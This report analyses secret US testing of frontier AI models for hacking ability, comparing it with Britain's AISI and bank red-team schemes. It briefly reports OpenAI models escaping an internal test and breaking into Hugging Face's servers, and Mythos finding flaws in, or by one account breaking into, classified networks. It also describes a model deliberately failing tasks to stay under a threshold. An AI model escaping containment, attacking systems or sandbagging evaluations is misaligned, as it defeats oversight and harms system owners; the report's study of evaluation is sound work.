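In October 2024 President Joe Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI (NSM-25). In the text, published on the government site govinfo, he gave the NSA's AI Security Center 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of models' capacity to detect, generate or worsen offensive cyber threats. The tests had to assess how much AI systems could speed up offensive operations if misused. Testers therefore need some idea of how fast hackers work without AI, which an intelligence agency may know better than anyone.

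But Biden did not tell the NSA to use its knowledge of foreign hackers, though in the memorandum's next paragraph, on nuclear and radiological risks, he told the Energy Department to prepare for tests that use "relevant classified threat information". The omission proves little, because NSA staff would hardly need to be told to consult their own agency's files. Still, the memorandum required only that the tests be classified, and a test can be classified because of its target or results alone.

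The US AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department that later became CAISI, had the separate job of testing at least two frontier models before release if the companies agreed. Agencies that ran their own tests had to share the results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

The NSA's deadline fell in February 2025, a month after Donald Trump replaced Biden. The 2024 instruction to the NSA no longer holds, because Trump withdrew Biden's memorandum in June 2026 and issued his own, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum rescinds NSM-25, which a law firm's summary, Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, confirms is Biden's text. In a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), officials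 called the old memorandum outdated.

Trump's memorandum does not repeat it but gives the NSA related work. The NSA and other agencies must work through the AI Security Center to form partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships may include sharing threat intelligence and running joint red-team exercises, so secret knowledge of attackers could reach a company's testers this way. However, the stated aim is to protect American AI from theft and attack, so the shared intelligence may mostly be about who is trying to steal a model.

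Trump also asked for standard methods of testing AI for national security, "at appropriate classification levels", and for an AI test range if money is available. The methods and the range could cover hacking, though much of the memorandum is about whether the AI that soldiers and spies use is reliable. A classified annex was due within 90 days, but outsiders can't know whether it adds anything about testing.

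### Civilian testers in classified settings

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, kept testing models through the change of president. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed agreements in August 2024 and later renegotiated them, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

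By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none, so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. A letter from Senator Budd's office cites reports that CAISI has since been told to stop publishing its findings.

The May agreements support testing in classified environments. This might mean only that CAISI's staff can run a model on a secure government computer. The agreements permit them to run an ordinary capture-the-flag challenge there or to build a test from intercepted Russian messages. NIST did not describe any particular classified test.

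Evaluators from across government can also take part in CAISI's tests, and they regularly give feedback through TRAINS, a taskforce CAISI convenes of experts from several agencies. This may be an easier way to use secret knowledge than a classified test. An NSA analyst could tell the builders of a range that their simulated security team is too alert, without explaining how she knows. Her advice would make the range more realistic without adding anything secret to it. NIST's announcement doesn't list the taskforce's members or describe their advice, so it is unclear whether anything like this has happened.

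In the same month, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed over who should evaluate models, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The administration's plans seemed to favour the spy agencies. Trump called off a first signing because he didn't want the government to slow innovation, then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

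### What the order requires

Section 3 of the order gave officials 60 days to develop the classified benchmark and a voluntary framework for working with AI companies. The White House text divides the work as follows. (The Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department.)

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Develop the benchmark and the framework | The treasury secretary, the secretary of war through the NSA's director, and the homeland security secretary through CISA's director |
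| Advise them | The White House chief of staff through the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, and the commerce secretary through NIST's director |
| Determine when a model is a covered frontier model | The NSA's director, in consultation with the national cyber director, the science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Department of War |
| Ask whether a model qualifies, and hand it over | The developer, if it chooses |

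CAISI had already tested dozens of models, but it is not named and so has no guaranteed part in building the benchmark. Its parent agency is among those consulted.

The NSA director's role is defined slightly ambiguously. The officials are to determine the threshold at which a model counts as covered, and "such a determination" belongs to the director. Read strictly, the text has him set the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that he both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch his mistakes. It proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, including one that MITRE runs, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Such centres already work with the agencies on secret projects, so their staff could check how the NSA had used its intelligence.

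The label is meant to help defenders as well as warn of danger. Elsewhere in the order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The NSA might therefore set the threshold partly by how well a model helps owners find flaws in their own software, which it could measure without knowing anything about foreign hackers.

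A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These partners may get the model before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. Thirty days should be enough to run an existing test. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range took less than two days, and testers can run several copies at once. But AISI needed five months to build that range, so the NSA would have to put any secret knowledge into its benchmark before a model arrived.

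Developers can decline to hand over a model, but they can't opt out of the label. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, complains that the NSA decides using a benchmark that companies can't see or contest. Being unable to opt out matters most for models already on sale, which the NSA can test without anyone's help. It can't easily test an unreleased model unless the developer provides it.

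Under the order, nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models, but the government could still use its powers under other laws to block one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the administration required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and AP reports that Anthropic complied by disabling them for all customers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes this as a nineteen-day shutdown under an export control order. She also mentions a restricted two-week rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and thinks companies cooperated that summer because resisting would have been worse for them. These episodes are evidence about government pressure but provide little evidence about the test, because the benchmark wasn't due until August.

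### The framework since August

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not release the document or say what measures it would use or when companies would start. Constantin (2026) adds in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not say who had seen it. At least three companies had apparently seen a draft, since Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent joint comments and won an assurance that they could keep comparing versions of a model during development without interference.

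The order treats the framework and the benchmark as separate tasks, so a company could know when to hand over its model but nothing about the tests the NSA would run on it. Finishing the framework also doesn't show that the benchmark was ready.

The White House left open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, out of the process, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Yet the attackers whom the NCSC observed that autumn often used cheap open models. If American agencies have seen foreign hackers doing the same, they have secret knowledge about which models to test. The framework gives them no way to act on it, but they could still download those models and test them separately.

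In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that access could mean, for example, using a company's online service, running a copy on government computers or testing the security of classified networks. Kosiba named no companies and did not say whether any had provided an unreleased model. The NSA also wants AI for its own work, so his remark is weak evidence that the testing programme was running.

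OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, provided better evidence in early September, when he said the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that companies don't have to disclose whether they took part, and that neither they nor the government has to publish the results. Altman also mentioned working with "the safety institutes" in the United States and Britain. That sounds more like CAISI and AISI than the NSA, so his statement doesn't establish that anyone ran the classified benchmark on Astra.

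The NSA is reorganising, with a new centre for AI. The change was due to begin in October and finish in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

The fullest account of what the NSA does with unreleased models came out in December. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the agency examines them more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He compares this to a secret system of regulation. Required approval would be hard to reconcile with a voluntary framework, but a company that took the NSA's advice to wait would have acted voluntarily. VandeHei doesn't name the models, describe any test or explain what "rejected" meant in practice.

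His main example is that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The administration asked them to pause this work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Officials worried that China might steal the results. In December the NSA publicly urged agencies to upgrade their encryption, though officials said recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

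Secret knowledge probably mattered here. The NSA breaks codes and protects them, so its mathematicians may be better able than anyone outside the agency to judge how dangerous a new method is. But their knowledge is of mathematics and the NSA's own work, and has little to do with how foreign hackers behave inside a network. The companies also discovered the problem themselves and brought it to the government, so the case doesn't show that a classified test found something public tests had missed.

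VandeHei writes that only the NSA has the skill and staff to test top models this way. That may be true of codebreaking, but CAISI's 40 evaluations make it doubtful for AI testing in general.

### Mythos on classified networks

Intelligence agencies tried Anthropic's Mythos on their own classified networks, an exercise that became public in June 2026. Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that within hours the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems". He named General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, as his source.

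Later that month an unnamed official gave AP a narrower account. The official said Anthropic and the agencies had run the tests together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme that lets selected organisations use Mythos to find flaws in important software. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, the official said, but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

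In both accounts Mythos was fast, but they differ on whether it broke into the systems and how many had problems. Warner was repeating what a general had told him, and The Next Web notes that he raised it to argue for mandatory testing before release, so he had a reason to use the most alarming version. The official may have wanted to reassure people. The narrower account is safer to rely on, because if Mythos did break into those systems within hours, it must also have found weaknesses in them within hours. That account also doesn't rule out that Mythos exploited some of the flaws later.

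Neither man explained what access the model started with, how much the testers helped it or how long human experts would have taken. Finding a flaw from an administrator's account is much easier than finding one from outside, so without these details the results can't be compared with those from AISI's ranges.

The exercise involved secret targets, but nobody has reported that it used secret knowledge of attackers. The results could still improve other tests. If the model found the same kind of mistake on many government networks, range builders with clearances could put similar mistakes into their simulated networks.

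The NSA may be gathering even more useful information by using Mythos itself. According to Defense One, *The New York Times* reported that the agency was experimentally trying the model on the defences of US military networks and evaluating how well it could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Results from real networks would let the NSA check a range's predictive validity, which most testers can't do. It could rank several models by their scores on a range and check whether the same models found the most weaknesses in real networks. If the rankings matched, the NSA would have good reason to trust the range; otherwise, it would know the range needed changing. This comparison would be incomplete, because finding weaknesses is only part of breaking in, but it might improve the benchmark more than an intelligence file on any one hacking group's habits.

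### How Britain divides the work

AISI designs cyber tests, runs them and publishes many of the results. It often gets access to models before launch, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The NCSC, which belongs to an intelligence agency but also advises the public, contributes what it knows about defending networks. For Zero Energy, NCSC staff helped review the network's design, and the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer explained what the results meant for real organisations.

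In the British arrangement, civilians are in charge of the test and people with access to secrets advise them, though it isn't public whether the NCSC's reviewers drew on secret files. Reviewers can correct only what they notice, and these reviewers apparently missed the route the models took. An agency that built the range itself would have more chances to use what it knew, but would probably publish less.

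AISI and the NCSC have also worked together on real government software. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month-long trial led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science ministry. Teams from nine government organisations met each week and used frontier models to search for flaws in code that departments had published.

The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools. One team passed each codebase through six AI stages, each challenging the previous stage's conclusions, and a person then checked every line. Another ran ordinary scanning software first, then used the models to investigate whether an attacker could combine several small weaknesses to get in.

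The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model use, or about £32 each. That figure excludes staff time, and departments already knew about and had contained some of the problems. Others were serious and new, including one that would have let an outsider run code on a machine used to build software for an important government service. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

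The government ran the trial because simulated tests give only a limited picture of real use. It concluded that how a team organised its work mattered more than which model it used, and that many models near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. If they are also about equally good at attacks, the American plan to vet only the most advanced closed models will miss some that are almost as useful to a hacker.

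Like the Mythos exercise, the trial used real targets, with no reported use of intelligence about attackers. But the trial's code was already public, so the teams could share it with AI companies after little extra review, and the government could publish what they found. A planned second phase will extend to departments' unpublished code. Some of those findings will be harder to describe openly, even if the method stays the same.

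### Does the classified benchmark contain any tradecraft?

The US government has not disclosed whether its benchmark contains any adversary tradecraft. The order requires a classified process for assessing "advanced cyber capabilities" but does not require the agencies to use intelligence on foreign hackers. The NSA could have built the process from ATT&CK and ordinary cyber ranges and still classified it.

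The NSA's leading role makes it more likely that the benchmark uses some secret knowledge, since its staff know about real intrusions and can consult colleagues who know more. But the agency has reasons to keep its best intelligence out. A benchmark that copied a hacking group's unpublished habits would reveal them to everyone who ran it or read its logs, possibly including the AI company whose model was being tested. The NSA has been careful about this before. The scripts its operators used to recognise foreign hackers gave them very little information about what they were looking for.

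The secrecy is weak evidence either way, because officials would have other reasons for it:

- Attackers could use a detailed public benchmark to measure and improve their own models. This would be true even if the benchmark contained only published techniques.
- Models can learn the answers to a test that has circulated widely. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI gives this as a reason for governments to have tests of their own. (CAISSI is CAISI's new name.)
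- The tests might include flaws or tools that the NSA uses in its own operations, or copies of American government networks.
- Companies lend the government unreleased models on condition that it protects their trade secrets.
- Early knowledge of what a new model can do might help American hackers and defenders. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the government would want to keep this advantage private.

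Some of these reasons justify much less secrecy than others. Scale AI kept the 600 questions in its chemistry benchmark away from the models but published results for about 30 models. A government worried only about models learning the answers could do the same. A government that also hides the threshold and the results needs another reason, such as protecting its own advantage or the companies' trade secrets. Neither reason implies that the benchmark contains anything about foreign hackers.

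Semafor's columnist also offers a simpler explanation, that there was not yet much to hide in August. The timetable gives this some support, since the order allowed 60 days for the benchmark, the threshold and the framework, while AISI needed five months for a single range. The NSA might have saved time by starting from tests it had developed under Biden's memorandum. If it did not, its August benchmark was probably a procedure and a collection of existing tests, and any tradecraft from its secret files would have had to be added later.

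## Who can see the results, and what is lost when others cannot?

Even a very realistic secret test does little good if its findings stay with the people who ran it. The engineers who trained the model may need to change it, companies may need to prepare their networks for it, and other testers may want to know what their own tests missed. In the United States, all of them face several barriers to reading a classified result.

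### How the barriers work

People can apply for a security clearance only if a government agency or a company with classified government work sponsors them. Investigators then look into their finances, foreign contacts and criminal records. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most of these checks, took about eight months on average to process a new top-secret clearance in 2024 and 2025. Even if the agency has since halved that time, an engineer who applied on the day her company gave the NSA a model would wait about three more months after the 30-day testing period ended.

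An engineer with a security clearance must still persuade whoever controls the information that she needs to know it. The NSA applied this rule strictly even to its own operators.

Intelligence agencies keep information from their most sensitive sources, such as intercepted messages, in compartments. Each compartment has a list of approved people, and even people with a top-secret clearance can't see what is in it unless they are on the list. Much of what agencies learn by spying on hackers is probably in compartments.

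Approved readers can read the material only in approved rooms, without their phones, and on computers with no internet connection. This is manageable for reading a ten-page report but awkward for investigating an AI model's behavior, because the engineer's model, training code and tools are on her company's ordinary network. She could read in the secure room that the model had done something alarming, but she couldn't copy the record of the run to her own computer to find out why.

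Only US citizens can get a US clearance. Officials occasionally give a non-citizen limited access, but not to intelligence or top-secret material. This rules out many AI researchers, though the best estimate of how many is indirect. The think tank MacroPolo used papers accepted by a major conference in 2022 to study where leading AI researchers had earned their first degrees. Of those working at American institutions, 37% had earned them in the United States and 38% in China. The 63% with first degrees from abroad is only a rough guide to the share of foreign nationals, because some of them have since become citizens and some researchers with American degrees never did.

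Together, these rules may leave few people who can read a finding. Suppose forty engineers at an AI company know a model well enough to correct a fault in it. Twenty are citizens, three of those have clearances from earlier jobs, and one of the three is approved for the right compartment. Only that engineer can read the finding, and she may have worked on a different part of the model.

### From the tester to the engineer

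An NSA analyst might know from intercepted messages about the state group that logs in to accountancy firms only during office hours. The analyst could then have the security team on a cyber range ignore daytime logins, as the real firms' teams do. If a new model, given only a goal, notices that nobody investigates those logins and keeps its access until the test ends, its developer would want to know that it can work out what defenders ignore.

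The analyst has to write up the run, and a new document takes on the classification of any secret it contains. A full record would reveal the blind spot, which she learned about from the intercepted messages, so the record could be as secret as the messages even though the model never saw them.

Someone must then decide whether to share the finding. The White House order tells the agencies to share assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", a phrase that sets no deadline. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, reads the order as leaving that decision to the NSA's director. The director might refuse because the finding would point to the source, or because American hackers want to use what the model discovered.

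If he agrees, the company needs a cleared employee with approval for that compartment, and a room where she can read the report. Companies that already do classified work may have both. The finding might not reach a small developer unless the agency writes a less secret version.

The cleared employee then has to brief the engineer who can change the model. If the engineer has no clearance, she can hear only what the agency has approved for release, perhaps that the model is too good at avoiding detection. It's hard to act on this warning without seeing which commands the model ran, what it had noticed about the alarms, and whether it did the same in other runs. She could try to reproduce the behaviour on an ordinary range, but if the security team there investigates every login, the behaviour may never appear.

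Suppose she changes the training anyway and sends the NSA a new version. If it passes, the model may have stopped looking for blind spots, or it may just refuse this particular task. If it fails, she has learned little. With the full record she might have fixed the fault in one attempt, but with only a verdict she may need several, and each uses part of the 30 days.

Other people need much less detail. A company deciding whether to limit a model to a few customers needs only the overall result. A software maker needs to know about a flaw in its program, but not which state exploits it. Secrecy does the most harm when somebody has to repair the model.

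The barriers can also make the test less accurate. A model's score depends partly on the software around it and the instructions it receives, and its developer usually knows best how to set these up. Testers who can't describe a task to the developer may run the model badly and underestimate what it can do.

It isn't publicly known whether the NSA has shared any assessment under the order. VandeHei's report that the administration "rejected or pulled back" several models suggests that some developers were told at least the outcome, since they could hardly have held a model back otherwise. Altman's description of the process as "productive" also hints at some feedback. There is no evidence, even indirect, that researchers outside the companies, whom the clause also covers, have received an assessment.

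### The halt at CAISI

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's story, says the instruction came as worry grew that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of the officials behind it. CAISI would apparently keep testing models and working with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction.

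Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. His best example was that CAISI had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products by publishing its research on security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Most of those businesses could not have read a classified version.

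Five Democratic senators also wrote a letter, and in August the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published another, from Representative Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary. Khanna asked the secretary to explain by 1 September why CAISI had been unable to publish its assessments and why it had removed documents about its testing agreements with companies. He also complained that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Turmoil at CAISI may have caused some of these gaps. One leader had lost the job after four days in April, and the next resigned in July after three months.

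Khanna's letter also contains evidence that the halt wasn't total. It cites a July assessment on NIST's website in which CAISI and AISI found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The instruction may have covered only American models, or officials may have relaxed it or made an exception for joint work with Britain.

### The dispute over British access

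AISI kept publishing results for American models, but its access became uncertain in September. Mint, citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model.

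Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which Anthropic said was available only to a set of US organisations. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but pointed out that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release.

The American request had a sensible purpose, since the owners of government networks have good reason to want the first look at a model that can find flaws in them. But the official's explanation was about the order of testing and did not suggest that British testers couldn't keep a secret. AISI works with the NCSC, whose parent agency has long shared secrets with the NSA. Such a delay could also hurt the public, because AISI publishes many of its results, while the American benchmark's results are secret.

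On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give models to AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account of the story, reports that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment. AISI has since published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is consistent with the *Telegraph*'s report but doesn't confirm it, because the original request also let companies share a model once the US government had tested it.

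### The lawsuit

In August 2026, the non-profit Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the text of the government's voluntary framework for reviewing models, the legal authority for it and the names of its participants. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) opened a lawsuit over the framework on 1 September. Its *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) asked the court to make the four bodies handle the requests quickly.

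The group isn't asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold, and the NSA isn't a defendant, so even a complete win would reveal little about how well the NSA tests models. It might still show who gets early access and under what rules.

One of Protect Democracy's arguments does concern the quality of testing. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI and two independent organisations published detailed reports about six weeks later. Protect Democracy argues that the evaluators now studying this failure can't know whether the government's review tests for it. The complaint is reasonable, but the answer is more likely to be in the benchmark than in the documents the group has requested.

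The first release, of 132 pages, came in mid-September. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything redacted except the names of two officials who took part in the correspondence.

On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found for a narrowed version of the request, 30 records totalling 60 pages, according to *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a small news site. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. By 6 November Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the records.

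One of those reasons seems to conflict with earlier statements. The government withheld the framework partly under the national security exemption in the freedom of information law, which applies only to information that officials have properly classified. But in August Constantin reported that the framework was not classified, and an official told Axios that just because documents were unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework since then. American rules allow this even after someone has requested a document, but under stricter conditions.

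The government's list of withheld records includes 28 messages, nearly all emails to AI companies, that identify the trusted partners who could use a covered model before release. The messages date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were choosing partners about five weeks before the date on the framework. Their description also suggests that the government was treating at least one model as covered by September, but it doesn't show what tests the model had been through. The government withheld the partners' names because they came from companies' confidential customer lists, which may be a good commercial reason but is unrelated to protecting knowledge of foreign hackers.

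### Do secret tests hide their mistakes?

Deana El-Mallawany, the lawyer leading the case, told Marcus that secrecy leads to "mistakes that could be avoided with greater transparency". Outsiders can't count the mistakes in a classified test, but they can look at how people found mistakes in other respected tests.

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real faults in software, and it judges each repair with automatic checks. OpenAI released it in 2024, after software developers had screened the problems for defects. In February 2026 OpenAI re-examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had checks that rejected correct repairs. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI needed no special access because the problems and checks are public. During 2026 it also found many faulty items in SWE-bench Pro,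 a harder programming test that Scale AI has partly published.

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, is mostly private. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch had the problems and their solutions, so it could check them against each other, which a reader who had seen only the models' scores could not have done.

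These cases only partly support El-Mallawany's claim. The faults in SWE-bench Verified lasted about eighteen months even though the benchmark was public, while Epoch corrected a mostly private benchmark. Finding the faults required someone with access to the problems and a reason to examine them closely. The NSA could get some of the same benefit from a second cleared team that had no part in building its benchmark.

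But fewer people may have a reason to look for certain faults in a hacking test. In a programming test, checks that reject correct repairs make a model look worse, so an AI company has good reason to find them. When a test measures danger, the company will often prefer a low score. Even with full access, it would look hardest for faults that make its model seem too dangerous. That would leave mostly the NSA and independent researchers to find faults that make the model seem too safe, and classification excludes most of those researchers.

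Such a fault could prevent the NSA from ever labelling a model as covered. Suppose 16% of the tasks in a secret hacking test fail to register a successful attack. No model can then score above 84%, so none can reach a threshold of 85%, however capable it is. If the scores were public, an outsider might notice that every strong model scored just under 84% and ask why. With secret scores, only NSA staff and others with access could notice the pattern.

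Government testers can also disclose flaws in their own tests. AISI told readers about the router mistake in Zero Energy and the Windows protection it had switched off, so that they could judge how much the models' success meant. If the range had been classified, readers given only the accurate summary that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs would have been rather misled.

### Which secrets need classification?

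OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also supports the case for secrecy. It found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, so their scores partly reflected memory. A private test set like Scale AI's chemistry benchmark prevents this without classification. FedScoop could still report that models answered about half the questions correctly and the best about 67%. Readers must trust the experts who wrote and reviewed the questions, though, and FrontierMath gives them some reason to be cautious.

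A private test can also leak to the model's developer, because testers who use the developer's online service send it every question. Civilian testers can forbid the developer to keep the questions, or they can run a copy of the model on their own isolated computers, although the NSA's classified systems may protect the questions better.

Secrecy also keeps a test from becoming a guide for attackers. A full record of a model's attack might teach them to repeat it, especially if it used an unpatched flaw. Testers can withhold the record and still publish a score and a general description, as AISI does. Hiding the score gives less protection, because attackers can try a released model and companies advertise what their models can do. Hiding the score may help more with an unreleased model, or with a cheap open one whose abilities nobody has noticed yet.

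The threshold is a harder case. A company that knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, perhaps by making the model fail certain tasks on purpose. But without knowing it, companies can't easily plan how much protection their next models will need. The government could tell developers the threshold in confidence, but researchers still couldn't judge whether it was sensible.

Classification is much harder to replace when a test contains intelligence about real hackers. A group that found its own unpublished habits in an AI test would probably change them, as the FSB changed Snake. The agency that supplied the intelligence might then lose its source, and the test would become less realistic. A confidentiality contract offers too little protection, because foreign spies would try to steal the test and the damage from a leak would be permanent. Vetted staff, isolated computers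 and criminal penalties make more sense.

Even so, protecting a source only requires withholding details that could reveal it. Hackers might learn something about intercepted messages from a separate score for break-ins through printer contractors, particularly if they had thought nobody knew about that route, but not from a statement that a model succeeded in nine runs out of ten. The NSA therefore has a good reason to keep some detailed scores secret and a much weaker one to withhold the overall result. Concern for sources is an even weaker reason to stop CAISI's reports, which its staff had written for the public.

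## How can secret knowledge shape tests that outsiders can run?

Bank regulators faced a similar problem years before anyone tested language models for hacking. They wanted private companies to test banks by attacking them as real criminals and spies would, but governments kept some of the best information about those attackers secret. The US military has instead used only testers with security clearances.

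### Attacking live banks

The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. Andrew Gracie, the official who announced it, said it would combine "the best available threat intelligence from government and elsewhere", Private Banker International reported.

A test now takes nine to twelve months, according to the 2024 edition of the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide*. A regulator asks a bank to take part, and the two agree which of the bank's services matter most and what an attacker might do to them. Only a few people at the bank know about the test, and its security team isn't told. The bank then hires an accredited intelligence company and an accredited attack team.

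The intelligence company spends about ten weeks on two reports. One describes what an attacker could find out about the bank, such as leaked documents or exposed servers. The other profiles the most likely attackers and sets out fictional scenarios based on real attacks. The bank gives the company some internal information, because a real attacker might spend months on research. The attack team turns the scenarios into a plan and must show which scenario each step comes from, a link the regulators call the "golden thread".

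The team then attacks the bank's live systems for about 14 weeks. If progress is slow, the bank can give the team a "leg up" to the next stage and record the help. AI testers could do the same, because if a model gets stuck at step three, they can't see what it would do at step ten.

GCHQ once formally took part in some of these tests, according to the Bank of England's *CBEST Implementation Guide* (2016). Its staff typically spent three weeks reviewing drafts of both reports, and sent comments to the intelligence company through the Bank of England. They also presented their own findings at a three-hour workshop with the bank being tested, the regulators and both companies. When a test needed GCHQ's review, the reports weren't final until the intelligence company had dealt with GCHQ's comments.

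A private intelligence company wrote the scenarios, and people with access to secrets corrected them. The Bank didn't allow the company to black out parts of the reports before passing them to the attack team, so GCHQ could contribute only what it was willing to let that team read.

The 2024 edition doesn't mention a GCHQ review. The regulators themselves comment on the reports, and government intelligence reaches banks in other ways. For example, regulators check whether a bank has signed up for a free NCSC service that warns organisations of threats to their networks, partly using feeds not available elsewhere. GCHQ may still advise on some tests informally, but the published process no longer depends on GCHQ.

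The European Union has a similar scheme, TIBER-EU, which the European Central Bank (ECB) and national central banks published in 2018, according to the ECB's *TIBER-EU* page. Countries choose whether to adopt it. Since January 2025 an EU law has required some financial firms to undergo such tests, and they can use TIBER-EU to comply.

Here too, a private company writes the scenarios. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025) requires it to produce at least three that together cover a service going down, altered data and stolen data. The company ranks attackers by intent and capability, gives evidence that they would target the firm being tested, and explains why it left others out. It must describe the attackers' methods using the latest version of ATT&CK, so gaps in that catalogue can carry over into the test. However, the ECB tells attack teams to be ready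 to change course and use other techniques.

Intelligence agencies have a smaller and less certain role. The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) lists them among the bodies a country may consult when setting up its scheme. A country can also produce a general report on threats to its financial sector, which the intelligence companies then use as a starting point. An agency that contributes to such a report has to remove its secrets only once, whereas GCHQ had to review each test. But a report on a whole sector may be too general to change the design of any one test.

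### What the attacks found

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) summarises 13 tests. Although the attackers that the test teams most often imitated included highly capable state groups, the teams got in and moved around by exploiting mostly basic weaknesses. These included unpatched systems, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets, badly tuned alarms and help desks that didn't check who was calling. The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test, and for the first time mapped what they saw to ATT&CK.

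If an attack team can reach a bank's important systems with a password from a spreadsheet, a state group has little reason to use its best secret methods there. Volt Typhoon's intruders were similarly sparing with such methods. But the 13 tests are only moderate evidence that public knowledge is enough. The scenarios came from commercial intelligence companies, so methods those companies didn't know about were unlikely to appear among the 469. The regulators also wanted to help other firms, so they had reason to focus on common problems.

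The NCSC added commentary to the findings. Its examples were Volt Typhoon, the criminal group Scattered Spider and the 2017 WannaCry attack, all of which were already well known.

The findings could still improve AI tests. AISI's Zero Energy range had no careless staff, and a range builder could add them using the Bank's summary, which describes what such staff tend to do. Outsiders have this information because the regulators published the findings without the banks' names, though the original test reports remain confidential.

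### Red teams with clearances

The US military's cyber red teams attack its own networks and weapons during exercises and tests. The NSA certifies the teams, and US Cyber Command accredits them. When they test a weapon, they can use official assessments of the threats it faces, which military intelligence staff write or approve. Because the team members hold clearances, nobody has to rewrite the intelligence for people without them.

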